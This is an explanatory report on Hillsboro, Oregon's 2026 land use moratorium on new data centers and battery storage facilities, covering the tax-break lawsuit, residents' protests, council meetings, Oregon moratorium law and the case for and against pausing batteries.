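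That January ruling is at most weak evidence of how the circuit court will rule, because it concerned a company's mistake in claiming an exemption after approval, while the June lawsuit concerns what officials did before and during approval. The ruling does show that a company with an authorization can still lose the exemption on a technicality.

### What a ruling could change

If the petitioners won, the companies could still build wherever they had land use approval, but they would owe ordinary property tax. Some might then decide that a project was no longer worth building. The lawsuit could therefore stop projects only indirectly, although Willamette Week's headline suggests that it could block 17 data centers.

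If the petitioners lost, the exemptions would survive, but a company that still needed land use approval for a new data center would have to wait for the city's moratorium to end. The moratorium does not cancel any exemptions, although it could delay a company's benefit from one by delaying construction.

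## How did public pressure lead the council to vote for a pause?

The council was discussing a pause two months before opponents went to court. On April 21, members considered temporarily stopping permits for new standalone data centers until the state issued guidance, according to Govly's *Hillsboro City Council Meeting* (2026), an automated summary on a website for government contractors. That month the council asked staff to schedule a work session on ways to pause development, and staff set it for June 2. By then the rush to apply for tax breaks was over, as companies had signed 13 of the 17 applications in the ten days after the April 21 meeting.

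Opponents had already campaigned in the winter against a state bill that, according to 1000 Friends of Oregon, would have given up 1,700 acres of prime farmland for data centers. The bill failed. On May 2, residents held an event in Washington County to call for a moratorium.

### May: tax breaks, a closed meeting and a primary

The tax breaks drew much wider public attention to the issue. In May, The Oregonian reported that some of the exemptions Hillsboro was approving would run decades into the future. Mike Rogoway, who covers data centers for the paper, said in KLCC's *Just say no to data centers* (2026) that residents were furious, and that even local activists had paid little attention to the industry until very recently.

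Council member Kipperlyn Sinclair asked for an emergency meeting and a freeze on new tax-break applications. Mayor Beach Pace answered that a meeting "without information would be pointless". Calling one required four of the council's seven members, including the mayor, to agree. Hoodline's *Hillsboro Council Calls Emergency Session Over Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) describes only Sinclair's request, although its headline suggests that the request succeeded. A freeze on new applications would have come too late anyway, because the city's own cutoff was May 7. Only halting the 17 applications the city had already received could have made much difference, and staff maintained that they had to process those.

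Pace instead scheduled a closed meeting on May 26 for the city attorney to advise the council on the applications and on HB 4084, the state law pausing new exemptions. The city announced the meeting and its subject in advance. Councils often take legal advice in private, but this meeting concerned decisions that residents already considered secretive. The plaintiffs in the tax-break lawsuit believe the city approved the applications around May 27. The timing doesn't show what advice the council received or whether that advice affected the approvals.

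The council got a more direct warning in the May primary. Janeen Sollman, a longtime state legislator from Hillsboro, lost, and Bartholomew reported that anger over data centers contributed to her defeat. Several of the future plaintiffs had worked to turn that anger into votes, including Sinclair, a candidate for the county commission, and Tammy Carpenter, a candidate for the state legislature. At the council's next big meeting on data centers, someone in the audience shouted that what happened to Sollman "should be a lesson to you guys".

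### What residents objected to

Many of the complaints about tax breaks were about schools. Aaron Nichols, a farmer and one of the plaintiffs, has children at an elementary school near the data centers. He told Courthouse News that parents there "fundraise for pencils" while the companies never contribute, and called the arrangement "closer to colonialism than it is economic development". Carpenter argued that the city has no need to pay the companies to come because they want to be in Hillsboro anyway. Jacob Roloff, another farmer, lives outside the city limits and objected that he can't vote for the council, even though its tax policy affects the local schools and county services.

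The complaint about secrecy concerned both the closed-door process and the city's notices of tax-break contracts. State law required the city to leave company names out of the notices, so residents couldn't tell from them who was getting the exemption.

Another complaint was that staff, rather than the council, normally decided on tax breaks and new data centers. Residents nevertheless accused the council of rubber-stamping projects, and they rejected the claim that the law left officials no choice. Nicole Cook told the council that this was "a mentality that does not lend itself to a thriving society". Sinclair, a council member, also objected to leaving these decisions to staff.

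Farmers worried about soil and land prices. Roloff said construction crews strip off the few inches of topsoil that make Willamette Valley land so productive, leaving clay that would take far too long to restore. Nichols paid a little over half a million dollars for 30 acres and a small farmhouse 12 years ago. A nearby 40-acre parcel with no buildings now has an asking price of $8 million, or $200,000 an acre, more than ten times what Nichols paid per acre. Nichols believes only data center developers can afford such land, but that is hard to check. Houses, warehouses and a sports stadium have also replaced farmland around Hillsboro.

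Carpenter and campaign volunteers knocked on tens of thousands of doors, and Carpenter said that people often brought up data centers after seeing their electricity bills go up. This is good evidence that voters connected the two, but it doesn't show that data centers caused the increases.

Some of the anger had little to do with data centers. In June a 19-year-old cyclist died in a crash at an intersection that residents had long called dangerous. Many of the people Courthouse News interviewed cited the crash as another case of the city not listening.

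### The June meetings

More than 200 people packed the council meeting on June 2, which lasted over four hours. Some wore T-shirts calling for Pace's recall. The council took no public comment during the work session, so residents spoke at the regular meeting that followed. Charolyn Concepcion pointed out that a company could get a tax break while paying wages barely above the state minimum. A carpenter who gave only the name Tino said the developers offered local workers no training, and wanted the city to require local hiring in return for tax breaks. Others urged the council to declare an emergency, sue the state, raise other taxes and fees on data centers, or commission studies of their effects.

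The council met again for five hours on June 9 and agreed on a long list of work for staff. According to the City of Hillsboro, staff were to examine the steps required for a temporary moratorium, possible new zoning rules, and closer review of each project's effects on utilities and the environment. Members also wanted studies of the industry's economic and environmental impact in Hillsboro.

The council considered helping households with their utility bills by using the fees paid by companies with tax exemptions. It also wanted to lobby the state for higher wage requirements and limits on applying for tax breaks in phases, as NTT had done with its six contracts. These were instructions to do research, and the council still had to approve any resulting policy.

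Data centers were not on the agenda on June 16, but residents raised them during public comment. As Simone Campbell criticized social media posts by council members Cristian Salgado and Rob Harris, Salgado began filming with a phone and said it was a livestream for the public. A woman in the audience then said Salgado had blown her a kiss. Courthouse News reports the kiss as fact, but OPB found that the meeting video did not show it, and Salgado denied intentionally blowing a kiss to taunt anyone. Harris, the council president, ended the meeting early.

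The next day, council member Elizabeth Case called for Salgado's censure and resignation. Harris said that Salgado had antagonized the community and should "evaluate his future on our city council". Olivia Alcaire thought the filming was inappropriate but did not trust the rest of the council to judge it fairly. She said colleagues would "jump on him because he's a Latino". Salgado complained of lies and personal insults from members of the public.

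The council held its next meeting online on June 23. Govly's *Hillsboro City Council special meeting* (2026) lists the penalties members discussed for Salgado, including removal from committees, a smaller stipend and training on bias and harassment. Members put off a decision until Salgado had responded, and Courthouse News later reported that the council had censured Salgado. The censure was for conduct at a meeting, not for supporting data centers. Also on June 23, the city manager promised monthly public reports that would include tax-break applications, partly addressing complaints about secrecy.

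### The campaign to recall the mayor

Pace missed the June 2, 9 and 16 meetings for a family vacation that, according to Harris, the mayor had planned more than a year earlier. Pace had missed only one other council meeting in eight years. Many residents still took the absence as indifference, and Alcaire said the mayor should have joined by video.

The recall campaign was more visible in the council chamber than in petition signatures. An online petition, *Recall Mayor Beach Pace* (2026), appeared on May 9, before the vacation became an issue, and had 81 signatures by June 23. It accuses Pace of breaking environmental promises and does not mention data centers or tax breaks. A petition on a website like Change.org cannot force a recall election, which requires a formal filing and signatures that election officials can verify.

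### The vote on July 27

On July 7 the council formally began updating the development code on data and energy storage, according to Govly's *Hillsboro City Council Meeting July 7, 2026* (2026). It held another work session on data centers on July 21. On the morning of Sunday, July 26, the city gave notice of a special meeting on a moratorium, to be held the next day.

Pace opened that meeting by explaining that the notice was short because, with more warning, technology companies could have rushed in applications before the halt began. The council had seen companies do this with tax breaks in the spring.

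Most of those who testified supported the pause. One speaker, who gave only the name Barbara, said taking time to gather the facts was "both prudent and ethical leadership". The opponents were mainly organizations: the Washington County Chamber of Commerce, the Westside Economic Alliance, and three unions representing electricians, carpenters and other workers. The unions' members build data centers, so they had an interest in seeing projects continue, although Tino's complaint in June shows that not every carpenter was happy with the industry.

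Jen Little, a vice president of the chamber, called data centers critical infrastructure. Bartholomew reported that the chamber wanted the city to finish its normal planning process, consult the affected businesses and let the governor's data center advisory committee complete its work before considering a moratorium.

Both sides wanted more study but disagreed about what should happen to new applications in the meantime. Under the chamber's approach, companies could have kept applying under the old rules for months. A company that applied in time could have gone ahead even if the city later decided that data centers didn't belong on that land. The April proposal also involved waiting for the state, but with permits on hold.

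Responding partly to objections about including batteries, Harris and Salgado said the city needed to understand the effects of both data centers and battery storage and change its code to deal with them. Salgado, whom Courthouse News described as a consistent supporter of data center projects, voted for the pause along with everyone else.

The City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) explains that the city's legal findings identify enough questions to justify a study, and that problems in other communities do not prove that Hillsboro has them. The council did not say that data centers were harmful. The city planned to begin its work without waiting for advice from the governor's committee, then act on the state's recommendations in a second phase in winter and spring 2027.

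### Did the council also require public hearings?

Courthouse News reported that the council unanimously approved two other measures in July. One required a full public hearing for every new data center project. The other set a 180-day pause on new agreements under the Strategic Investment Program, which offers large projects a partial property tax exemption.

The hearing requirement is very unlikely to have taken effect in July. It would have needed a change to the development code, and the city planned to release the first draft changes in August and hold council votes in September and October. The article may have described the code update that the council started on July 7 as if it were already law.

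The 180-day pause does not appear in the city's notice of the July 27 vote or in its timeline of council action, and the city described the moratorium as dealing solely with land use. Washington County could have adopted the pause, since Oregon counties help negotiate these agreements, or the article's description could be a mistaken reference to the six-month extension available under the moratorium. Without a resolution from either government, the 120-day stop on land use applications is the only July halt that can safely be attributed to the council.

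### What moved the council?

Public pressure played a part, and the city acknowledged it. In the City of Hillsboro's notice of the vote, Pace said the council had "heard the questions and concerns from our community". Rogoway contrasted the mayor's tone that day with an Instagram video from the spring that presented the tax breaks as economic development. Rogoway thought changes in the council's membership also mattered. Some members sympathized with residents from the start, and others came to sympathize later.

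The crowds were not a representative sample of Hillsboro, but polling suggests their views were common. *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co* (Brannan, 2026) cites a statewide August poll in which 71% of Oregonians opposed data centers and 66% wanted cities to ban their construction. The council voted before that poll came out.

Fear of losing office is a plausible motive, though no council member is on record as giving it. Three challengers were running against incumbents whom critics accused of rubber-stamping data centers, and Sollman's defeat had shown that the issue could cost a politician a seat. (Candidates who promised to rein in data centers went on to win widely in the county in November.)

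The lawsuit's influence is more doubtful. The plaintiffs filed it on June 22, almost two weeks after the council asked staff how to enact a moratorium and two months after members first discussed a pause. The lawsuit could have added urgency in July, but the moratorium did not resolve it, because the contested tax breaks stayed in place. Sinclair, a council member and plaintiff, had been pushing for a freeze since May. The simplest explanation is that the same opposition led to both the lawsuit and the moratorium, and neither caused the other.

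## What does the moratorium stop, and what does it leave alone?

From July 27 to November 24, 2026, Hillsboro would not accept land use applications for new or expanded data centers or battery storage facilities "proposed as a primary use".

### When does a server room count as a data center?

The council's resolution defines "primary use" by size. According to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026), a data or battery facility is a primary use if it makes up any of these:

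- more than 20% of the total square footage of the structures on a site
- more than 20% of the original construction value
- more than 20%, or more than 20 megawatts, of the site's contracted or available electrical capacity

A standalone data center is clearly a primary use because it takes up the whole site. The tests matter for businesses that want to run their own servers alongside other work. The City of Hillsboro gives the example of a manufacturer with offices, a fabrication space, and a smaller data center on the same lot. City planners call that data center an accessory use.

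Here is how the electrical test would apply to a server hall inside a factory:

| Factory's total capacity | Server hall | Share of capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 megawatts | 25 megawatts | 16.7% | Fails, because it is over 20 megawatts |
| 150 megawatts | 15 megawatts | 10% | Passes |
| 50 megawatts | 12 megawatts | 24% | Fails, because it is over 20% |
| 50 megawatts | 8 megawatts | 16% | Passes |

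On sites with less than 100 megawatts, the percentage is the tighter limit. On larger sites, the 20-megawatt cap is tighter.

A hall that passes the electrical test can still fail on floor area. If the 15-megawatt hall took up 90,000 square feet of a 400,000-square-foot factory, or 22.5%, the city would not accept the application.

These examples assume that exceeding either electrical limit is enough, which is the natural reading of the city's notice. If the council meant whichever limit is larger, the 150-megawatt factory could have a hall of up to 30 megawatts. The notice also leaves unclear whether servers count toward construction value, and whether "original" value means what an older factory first cost to build. If "original" does mean that, even a small modern server hall might exceed 20%. The resolution itself would settle these questions. The City of Hillsboro lists it among the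 meeting materials as an "Amended Resolution & Findings", so the final text probably differs from an earlier draft.

### What can continue?

Existing data centers can keep operating, and developers who had already filed land use applications can go ahead. That should include the seven sites the city counted in July as under construction or seeking permits. The city can still issue building permits for these projects because the moratorium covers only land use applications.

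The moratorium covers expansions, so an existing data center can't add a building while it lasts. Replacing old servers inside a finished building probably needs no new land use approval. If so, the moratorium has little effect on the seven tax-break applications from the spring that were for reinvestment in existing data centers.

All 17 tax-break approvals remain in place. Ten involve vacant sites, and any of those companies that had not also applied for land use approval by July 27 must wait. A delay would hardly matter to NTT, whose first exemption is not due to start until 2036.

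### Why did the city give only one day's notice?

Under *ORS § 227.178*, Oregon cities must judge a land use application by the standards that applied when the developer first submitted it. This holds even for an incomplete application, as long as the developer supplies the missing information within 180 days.

The first submission can contain very little. The Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals (2017), the state body that hears land use disputes, described a subdivision application that consisted of a one-page form. The date of that form could determine which rules applied to the whole project if the developer completed the application in time.

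Under the version of the city law published by CounselStack, an incomplete application becomes void on the 181st day if the city has told the developer what is missing and the developer does not respond. The developer can avoid this by stating in writing that it will provide nothing more, and the city must then decide based on the information it has.

A company that filed an incomplete application in Hillsboro on Friday, July 24, could therefore have taken until January 20, 2027, to complete it. The city would have had to apply the zoning rules in effect when the company filed, even if the council had since changed them. This protection can also extend to later permits. In a 2000 case summarized in the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals' *Local Government Procedures*, the city of Gladstone had approved a variance, an exception to its zoning rules, and set a time limit for construction. When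 the owner applied for a building permit within that time, the city had to apply the standards from the date of the variance application.

This is why Mayor Beach Pace worried about a rush of applications. One day's notice, on a Sunday, left companies almost no time to file once they knew the date of the moratorium. But they already knew that the council was considering one. The City of Hillsboro published a summary of the council's June 9 discussion on June 11, more than six weeks before the vote.

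### What does state law require?

Oregon lets cities adopt moratoriums but limits how they do it, mainly through sections 197.505 to 197.540 of the *Oregon Revised Statutes*. Lawmakers wrote these rules partly because a moratorium in one city can harm property owners and disrupt neighboring governments' plans for housing and jobs.

The council could not have avoided these rules by quietly telling staff to delay applications. A city that makes a practice of delaying or stopping permits must adopt a formal moratorium or a strategy to address a shortage of public facilities. In a 1999 case summarized in the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals' *Moratoria*, the board ruled against the city of Stayton, which had refused to consider annexation requests until it updated its inventory of buildable land. The board treated that refusal as a moratorium. A city can still reject a project that its code does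 not allow, so Hillsboro does not need a moratorium to keep data centers out of a zone once its code bars them there.

State law allows a moratorium on either of two grounds:

- **Shortage of public facilities:** new development would need more water, sewer, road or similar capacity than the area has.
- **Compelling need:** existing rules cannot prevent serious and lasting harm while the city prepares better ones.

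Hillsboro appears to have relied on compelling need as the legal ground for its moratorium. Bartholomew reported that City Attorney Chad Jacobs told the council about the law's 120-day limit, which applies only to that ground. The city has also described the moratorium as time to study and write rules, rather than as a response to a shortage.

Whichever ground it uses, a city must notify the state, make written findings and hold a public hearing before it adopts a moratorium.

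### Did Hillsboro notify the state in time?

The notice must reach the Department of Land Conservation and Development, the state's planning agency, at least 45 days before the final public hearing. For a hearing on July 27, the deadline was June 12. The council asked staff on June 9 to examine the steps toward a moratorium, so staff had three days to send the notice if they waited for that instruction. They could have sent it earlier, because the council had been discussing a pause since April.

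The city's announcement of the vote does not give the date of the state notice, and neither does its later explanation of the moratorium. It is therefore unclear whether Hillsboro met the deadline. Missing it could be serious, because the moratorium law has no exception for emergencies. (A city that wants to change its zoning code, by contrast, can send its proposal to the state late if an emergency requires it.)

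The one-day public notice does not conflict with the 45-day rule, because the statute requires 45 days' notice only to the state agency. The moratorium law sets no minimum period for telling residents or developers about the hearing. Daily Tidings described the rule as 45 days' notice of a public hearing and a vote, which makes it sound like a warning to the public.

### Are "potential questions and concerns" enough?

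A city that claims a compelling need must make at least five findings about urban land. Hillsboro's public statements support some of them better than others:

| What the city must find | How strong Hillsboro's case looks |
|---|---|
| Existing rules cannot prevent "irrevocable public harm" | Weak, because the city has not concluded that there is harm |
| The moratorium does not unreasonably restrict the supply of housing or of commercial and industrial space | Fairly strong, because it covers only data centers and batteries |
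| Other ways to achieve the same goal are unsatisfactory | Open to dispute, because the city could have gone straight to new zoning |
| The harm from not acting outweighs the effects on other local governments | Hard to judge without a conclusion about harm |
| The city has the resources to finish the new rules in time | Strong for the basic zoning rules, weaker for later standards |

The main difficulty is that the statute requires more than unanswered questions about harm. The City of Hillsboro states that its legal findings "do not conclude" that data centers or battery facilities harm the local environment or economy. The findings identify only "enough potential questions and concerns" to justify a study.

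The Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals has called the compelling-need standard "stringent". In a 1990 case about a halt on housing in Bandon, it rejected findings that did not explain why building under the existing rules would necessarily cause irrevocable harm.

Parts of the Bandon litigation would help Hillsboro, however. The board held that a city need only use reasonably available information, so it does not have to finish difficult or expensive studies first. It also accepted that a city could show irrevocable harm by pointing to the likely effect of new houses on its plan to buy land unusually well suited to a park. Hillsboro could make a similar argument about industrial land. The city wants data centers to support businesses that provide living-wage jobs, and a site occupied by a data center may be unavailable to a factory for decades. The city would still have to show that the loss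 was likely and serious.

The closest precedent is less favorable. In April 2015, Columbia County adopted a 120-day moratorium on new and expanded marijuana facilities because, as Willamette Law Online's *Kovash v. Columbia County* (2015) explains, it wanted time to write zoning rules for them. The appeals board found no compelling need, because the county had enough time to adopt zoning rules and itself believed they could prevent the harm. The county preferred to wait to avoid amending its rules twice, but the board ruled that administrative convenience did not justify bypassing the normal planning process.

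Hillsboro's moratorium has the same length and much the same purpose. The city's best answer is probably that ordinary rezoning would have failed because developers could have filed under the old rules first. A city must send a proposed code change to the state at least 20 days before the first hearing, which would have given developers time to rush in applications, as companies had done for tax breaks in the spring. But developers can rush to file before almost any rezoning, so the board might want evidence that these particular projects would do irrevocable harm.

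Hillsboro has a better case on resources. In the Bandon litigation, the board accepted findings that described possible rule changes, noted that Bandon had hired more staff, and concluded that the work could be done in time. Hillsboro reassigned staff from other projects and scheduled the final vote on its first zoning changes for October 6, seven weeks before the moratorium was due to end.

Hillsboro put off design and development standards until 2027. The City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* (2026) explains that the city first needs studies and local evidence so that the standards can survive a legal challenge. An opponent could argue that the city knew from the start that it could not finish in 120 days. But the statute allows interim rules, and the October zoning changes might be enough. In testimony on July 27, Capage (2026), of the advocacy group Renewable Northwest,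 asked the council to regulate batteries separately once the city had "adequate resources", which is one of the subjects on which the law requires a finding.

Judging by the city's public explanation, the moratorium was vulnerable to a challenge. But the resolution's findings may make a stronger case for harm than the city's summary of them does.

### Who could challenge the moratorium?

Only the Land Use Board of Appeals can review a moratorium directly, so the circuit court judge in the tax-break lawsuit cannot decide whether the pause is lawful.

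Other governments and anyone whose interests the moratorium substantially affects can appeal. A landowner who can no longer develop a site for a use that its zoning allows would qualify, even if they had not testified at the hearing. The board must invalidate a moratorium that violates the statute, but it accepts the city's factual findings if the record contains substantial evidence for them. It considers only the record from the time of the decision, so Hillsboro could not use its later studies to support the original findings.

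Opponents have 21 days to appeal after a moratorium becomes final. If Hillsboro's became final on the day of the vote, the deadline was August 17. The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026) does not mention an appeal, but the article is short and concerns the council's next vote, so this is only weak evidence that nobody filed one.

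Companies also had little to gain from an appeal. In *Kovash v. Columbia County* (2015), the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals invalidated a marijuana moratorium on September 17, three weeks after it was due to expire. At the same pace, an appeal in Hillsboro would have produced a ruling in mid-December.

### How long can it last?

The council can extend the moratorium by up to six months, as the city says. OPB reported that the extension would be another 120 days, but the statute's 120-day limit applies to the first period, not the extension. A full six-month extension from November 24 would end in late May 2027.

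To extend the moratorium, the council must give the state agency at least 14 days' notice and hold another public hearing. It must also find in writing that the original problem still exists and that the city is making reasonable progress, and it must set an end date. The law allows no more than three extensions of a moratorium based on a shortage of public facilities. It doesn't limit the number of extensions for a moratorium based on compelling need, so a second extension may be possible.

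The council cannot amend the moratorium while extending it. Public.Law's *ORS 197.520* cites a 2008 case in which Oregon's Court of Appeals ruled that a city must repeat the full adoption procedure to amend a moratorium. When Portland tried to combine an amendment with an extension, the extension was invalid. If Hillsboro wanted to raise the 20-megawatt limit or remove batteries from the moratorium, it would have to give the state another 45 days' notice, make new findings and hold a new hearing.

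## Why was battery storage included?

Council members included batteries because they thought the city did not yet understand their effects and needed rules for them. Portland General Electric (PGE), the utility that supplies most of Hillsboro, asked the council to leave batteries out, and so did clean energy advocates. The protests had been about data centers. Courthouse News' long account of the protests mentions batteries only in a photo caption.

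### What does a grid battery do?

A grid battery stores electricity at one time of day and releases it at another. It loses a little in the process and doesn't generate any. Portland General Electric's *Storing all that Good Energy* explains that storage is useful because wind farms often produce power at night and solar panels produce most at midday, but customers usually use the most electricity in the evening.

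A battery can charge when electricity is cheap and discharge when demand peaks, which helps the utility avoid buying expensive power at short notice. Supply and demand on a grid must also match from moment to moment, and a battery can deliver power almost immediately if a power plant fails.

Megawatts measure how fast a battery can deliver electricity, and megawatt-hours measure how much it can deliver before it runs out. PGE's Hillsboro battery can deliver 75 megawatts for four hours, or half that for eight hours, so it stores about 300 megawatt-hours.

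PGE estimates that 475 megawatts of such batteries can supply about 300,000 homes for four hours. At that rate, the 75-megawatt Hillsboro battery could supply about 47,000 homes. It could not power a 200-megawatt data center campus alone, because it can't deliver more than 75 megawatts at once. A campus that size would use 300 megawatt-hours, the battery's full charge, in an hour and a half.

### Which batteries does Hillsboro have?

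The lithium-ion site on Huffman Street is almost certainly Constable, which Portland General Electric (PGE) owns. The company's *PGE Energizes 475 MW of Battery Energy Storage to Boost Grid Reliability* (2025) describes Constable as a 75-megawatt lithium-ion system in Hillsboro that began operating in December 2024. Constable matches the Huffman Street site in size, type and city, but the announcement gives no street address.

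The Constable project seems to have been called Evergreen earlier. EnergyTech's *Portland General Electric acquires future 75-MW Battery Storage project* (2023) reported that PGE would put Evergreen at a new Hillsboro substation. Evergreen and Constable have the same size, owner, city and builder, the construction company Mortenson.

The Constable battery serves PGE's whole system. Nearby data centers draw on the same grid, but PGE did not build the battery for any one of them.

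The data center company Aligned planned an on-site battery to get its Hillsboro data center connected to PGE's grid sooner. The data center was already built, but PGE could not promise it full power, possibly for years. An executive at the battery company Calibrant explained in Energy-Storage.news' *Turning data centres from a 'potential liability to a grid asset'* that the obstacle was the 72 megawatts the building would add to peak demand. Aligned announced the battery project in October 2025 and expected it to start operating in 2026.

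| | Constable | Aligned's battery |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 75 megawatts | 31 megawatts |
| Stored energy | About 300 megawatt-hours | 62 megawatt-hours |
| Time at full power | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Main purpose | Serve all PGE customers | Speed up one data center's connection |
| Who pays for it | PGE | Aligned and Calibrant |

If the data center were running at its full 72 megawatts, the battery could cut its demand on the grid by 31 megawatts, to 41, for two hours. Over a four-hour peak, it could cut demand by only 15.5 megawatts. Chambliss, an Aligned executive, writes in *Solving for Speed-to-Power* that the battery would recharge when the grid was less busy. It therefore eases the peak without reducing the site's total electricity use.

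Calibrant says other customers pay nothing for the project. This claim covers the battery, not the power plants and lines that a growing data center industry needs.

A developer has also proposed a battery on 9.52 acres along Northwest West Union Road, just north of the city. The land is in a county farm and forest zone, according to Washington County's *Recommendation & Staff Report*. The county decides that application, so the city's moratorium does not apply to it.

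### The case for leaving batteries out

Renewable Northwest, a nonprofit whose members include battery developers and environmental and consumer groups, made the fullest objection. In written comments for the July 27 meeting, its outreach director, Capage, argued that batteries and data centers are "very different facilities" that raise different questions. The group supported new standards for batteries but wanted the city to write them separately. It mentioned its experience with similar work in other Northwest counties.

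Capage also made a procedural argument based on state law's requirement for a finding about resources. City staff had prepared a work plan for data centers, but Capage had seen no similar plan for batteries and thought the lack of one would make a "timely and thoughtful process difficult".

A PGE representative also asked the council to exempt batteries, calling them an important part of a reliable energy system, according to Bartholomew. PGE has a commercial interest, since it owns Constable and buys storage from other companies. But its basic point about reliability is sound, because a battery that charges at night and discharges in the evening reduces the strain that data centers and everyone else put on the grid.

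### Were the councilors right to treat them together?

Council members Cristian Salgado and Rob Harris accepted that the two uses are different, but answered that batteries and data centers often come together and that the city needed to understand both before changing its code.

Aligned's project supports the first part of that answer. In April, the city's economic development director, Dias, had also listed "pairing with energy infrastructure" among recent trends in the data center industry. Constable is a counterexample because PGE chose it through a general search for new power supplies.

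Data centers and grid batteries may be suited to the same land, even when the projects are unrelated. Grid batteries need to be close to a large substation, as Voice of San Diego's *Fire Panic* (2024) explains, and data centers also need large power connections. This is a reason to plan for them together, although batteries may need less land. The proposed battery on West Union Road would use less than ten acres, while the data center sites the city counted in July averaged about 25 acres.

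The council could have tried to exempt batteries that serve the public and stop only those tied to data centers, but that line is harder to draw than it looks:

- **By connection:** Aligned's battery is on the utility's side of the meter, and PGE can call on it when the grid is under stress. An exemption for batteries connected directly to the grid might have covered it.
- **By owner:** The energy company NextEra owns a 200-megawatt battery in nearby Troutdale that serves PGE's customers under a 20-year contract. An exemption for utility-owned batteries would have left out a similar project in Hillsboro.

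An exemption based on a battery's main purpose could have worked, but the city would have needed to define that purpose and decide how to check it.

The risk that developers would rush to apply under the old rules is a weaker argument for pausing battery storage than for pausing data centers, because neither the city nor the press appears to have identified any battery developer preparing to apply.

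The councilors also said that the city had not studied batteries enough. This is true, but it does not fully explain why the city included them, because a city can lack knowledge about many uses without halting them all. The city promised to research the effects of both data centers and battery storage, and its later schedule covered "data and energy storage" together. This partly answers Capage's complaint about the missing work plan.

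Batteries still got less attention than data centers. The data center questions in the city's August survey included specific zones and acreage limits. The only question about batteries described the amendment as one that would "define the use and include limitations for the use", which gave residents little to respond to.

### How serious are the fire and siting concerns?

The main safety concern with lithium-ion batteries is thermal runaway, in which a damaged or defective cell overheats, gives off flammable gas and heats the cells around it until they fail too. These fires are hard to put out, and firefighters may let the unit burn while they protect nearby equipment.

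In January 2025, a fire at a very large battery storage plant in Moss Landing, California, forced more than 1,000 people to leave their homes. That plant kept its batteries inside one large building. Many newer plants use outdoor containers spaced apart to make it harder for a fire to spread.

A smaller fire in Escondido, California, is a closer comparison for Hillsboro. The City of Escondido's *Ordinance Number 2025-06R* (2025) records that firefighters responded on September 5, 2024, to a fire at a 30-megawatt lithium-ion battery owned by the local utility. A Voice of San Diego article published that day describes what appears to be the same battery, next to a substation in an industrial part of the city. Residents had paid it little attention, but they were fighting another company's proposal for a battery closer to homes, even after the company had shrunk the project by 20% to leave more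 space around it.

Putting batteries on an industrial site can therefore reduce the number of people at risk from a fire, though it doesn't prevent one. This supports rules on where batteries may go and how far they must be from homes. It is a weaker reason to stop every new battery, including one beside a substation in an industrial district.

Hillsboro could draw on existing safety standards. The National Fire Protection Association's standard for energy storage, NFPA 855, covers matters such as spacing, fire detection and explosion protection. The UL 9540A test forces a cell into thermal runaway to measure how far the fire spreads. *Overview of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (Jackman, 2025), an Oregon energy department report for the state's Energy Facility Siting Council, had also reviewed the technology's safety and environmental effects. Capage noted that the reference materials given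 to Hillsboro's staff already included information on national safety standards and fire training.

Under national standards, cities decide which zones allow batteries and whether to require extra buffers. Hillsboro left buffers and other design rules until 2027, so the first 120 days of the moratorium could not produce a full set of siting rules. The City of Hillsboro does not mention fire in its public explanation of the moratorium.

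Other places have paused battery storage separately from data centers, which supports Capage's view that a city can handle the two separately. Auburn, Washington, halted applications for energy storage in May 2025 and extended the halt by six months in November to update its land use categories, according to the Auburn Reporter's *Council extends moratorium related to energy storage* (2025). A draft ordinance from the City of Snoqualmie, also in Washington, says the city's rules did not specifically address batteries, a reason that would also fit Hillsboro.

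### What could the delay cost?

A 120-day pause probably had little effect on PGE. Early in 2026, the utility finished contracts for about 1,015 megawatts of wind, solar and battery storage, due to start serving customers in 2027 and 2028, according to Hoodline's *PGE’s 1,000‑Megawatt Power Play Aims To Keep Portland Cool And Plugged In* (2026). None of those projects appears to be in Hillsboro. The moratorium does not affect Constable, which is already running.

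The moratorium would do more harm to a new battery project that was ready to apply. PGE announced Constable in April 2023 and had it running about 20 months later. A four-month wait would add a fifth to that time, and a ten-month wait, if the council used the full six-month extension, would add half. If a battery of Constable's size opened 120 days late, it would miss the chance to move about 36,000 megawatt-hours to peak hours, assuming one full discharge a day. A developer might make up some of the time by doing other work during the pause.

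A developer that missed a deadline for federal tax credits because of a local pause could lose far more than a few months of income. PGE told state regulators that these credits can cut a project's cost by as much as half, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PGE receives regulatory approval to increase price of 1GW BESS portfolio*. Tariffs on imported batteries are another risk because they can change after a developer plans a project but before it buys the equipment.

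Moratoriums can also outlast their original purpose. Southampton, New York, adopted a six-month battery moratorium in August 2023 and extended it twice. When it ended about two years later, the town adopted rules that all but banned large batteries, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Local authorities enact moratoriums on large-scale BESS development in Oregon, New York*. Hillsboro has said it wants to allow energy storage in "strategic ways", so its moratorium may not end the same way.

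Hillsboro's pause on battery storage also ran counter to state policy. In Executive Order 25-29, Governor Tina Kotek directed state agencies to streamline permits for energy storage, according to the Oregon Department of Energy's *Draft Report on Siting and Permitting Large-Scale Electricity Infrastructure* (2026). The order applies to state agencies, so it did not by itself stop a city from adopting a moratorium.

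### Did the new code treat batteries separately?

The August draft proposed to define battery storage as its own use, with its own limits, so the city could allow a battery where it barred a data center, or the reverse. In October the council unanimously approved zoning rules for both uses, according to The Portland Focal. But batteries stayed under the same moratorium as data centers, and the extension the council was due to consider on November 17 covered both.

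## What do data centers cost Hillsboro, and what do they bring?

The council paused new data centers because the city lacked local evidence about their effects. The evidence that does exist is much better on some subjects than on others. For example, the city has a reasonable estimate of how much water data centers use, but nobody seems to have published a noise measurement. Many of the figures in the local debate come from the city's public information page or from a point-by-point rebuttal published in May by Tualatin Riverkeepers, one of the groups suing over the tax breaks.

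### How much of PGE's growth comes from data centers?

Data centers probably account for most of the recent growth in electricity demand on PGE's system. *POWER Act*, a flyer from supporters of the 2025 state law of that name, compares data centers with population growth. Between 2019 and 2024, PGE's system gained about 60,800 people, while data centers added as much demand as another 406,000 people would have. If those 406,000 people lived in typical households using 780 kilowatt-hours a month, they would draw an average of about 175 megawatts, a little less than the capacity QTS advertises for its Hillsboro campus.

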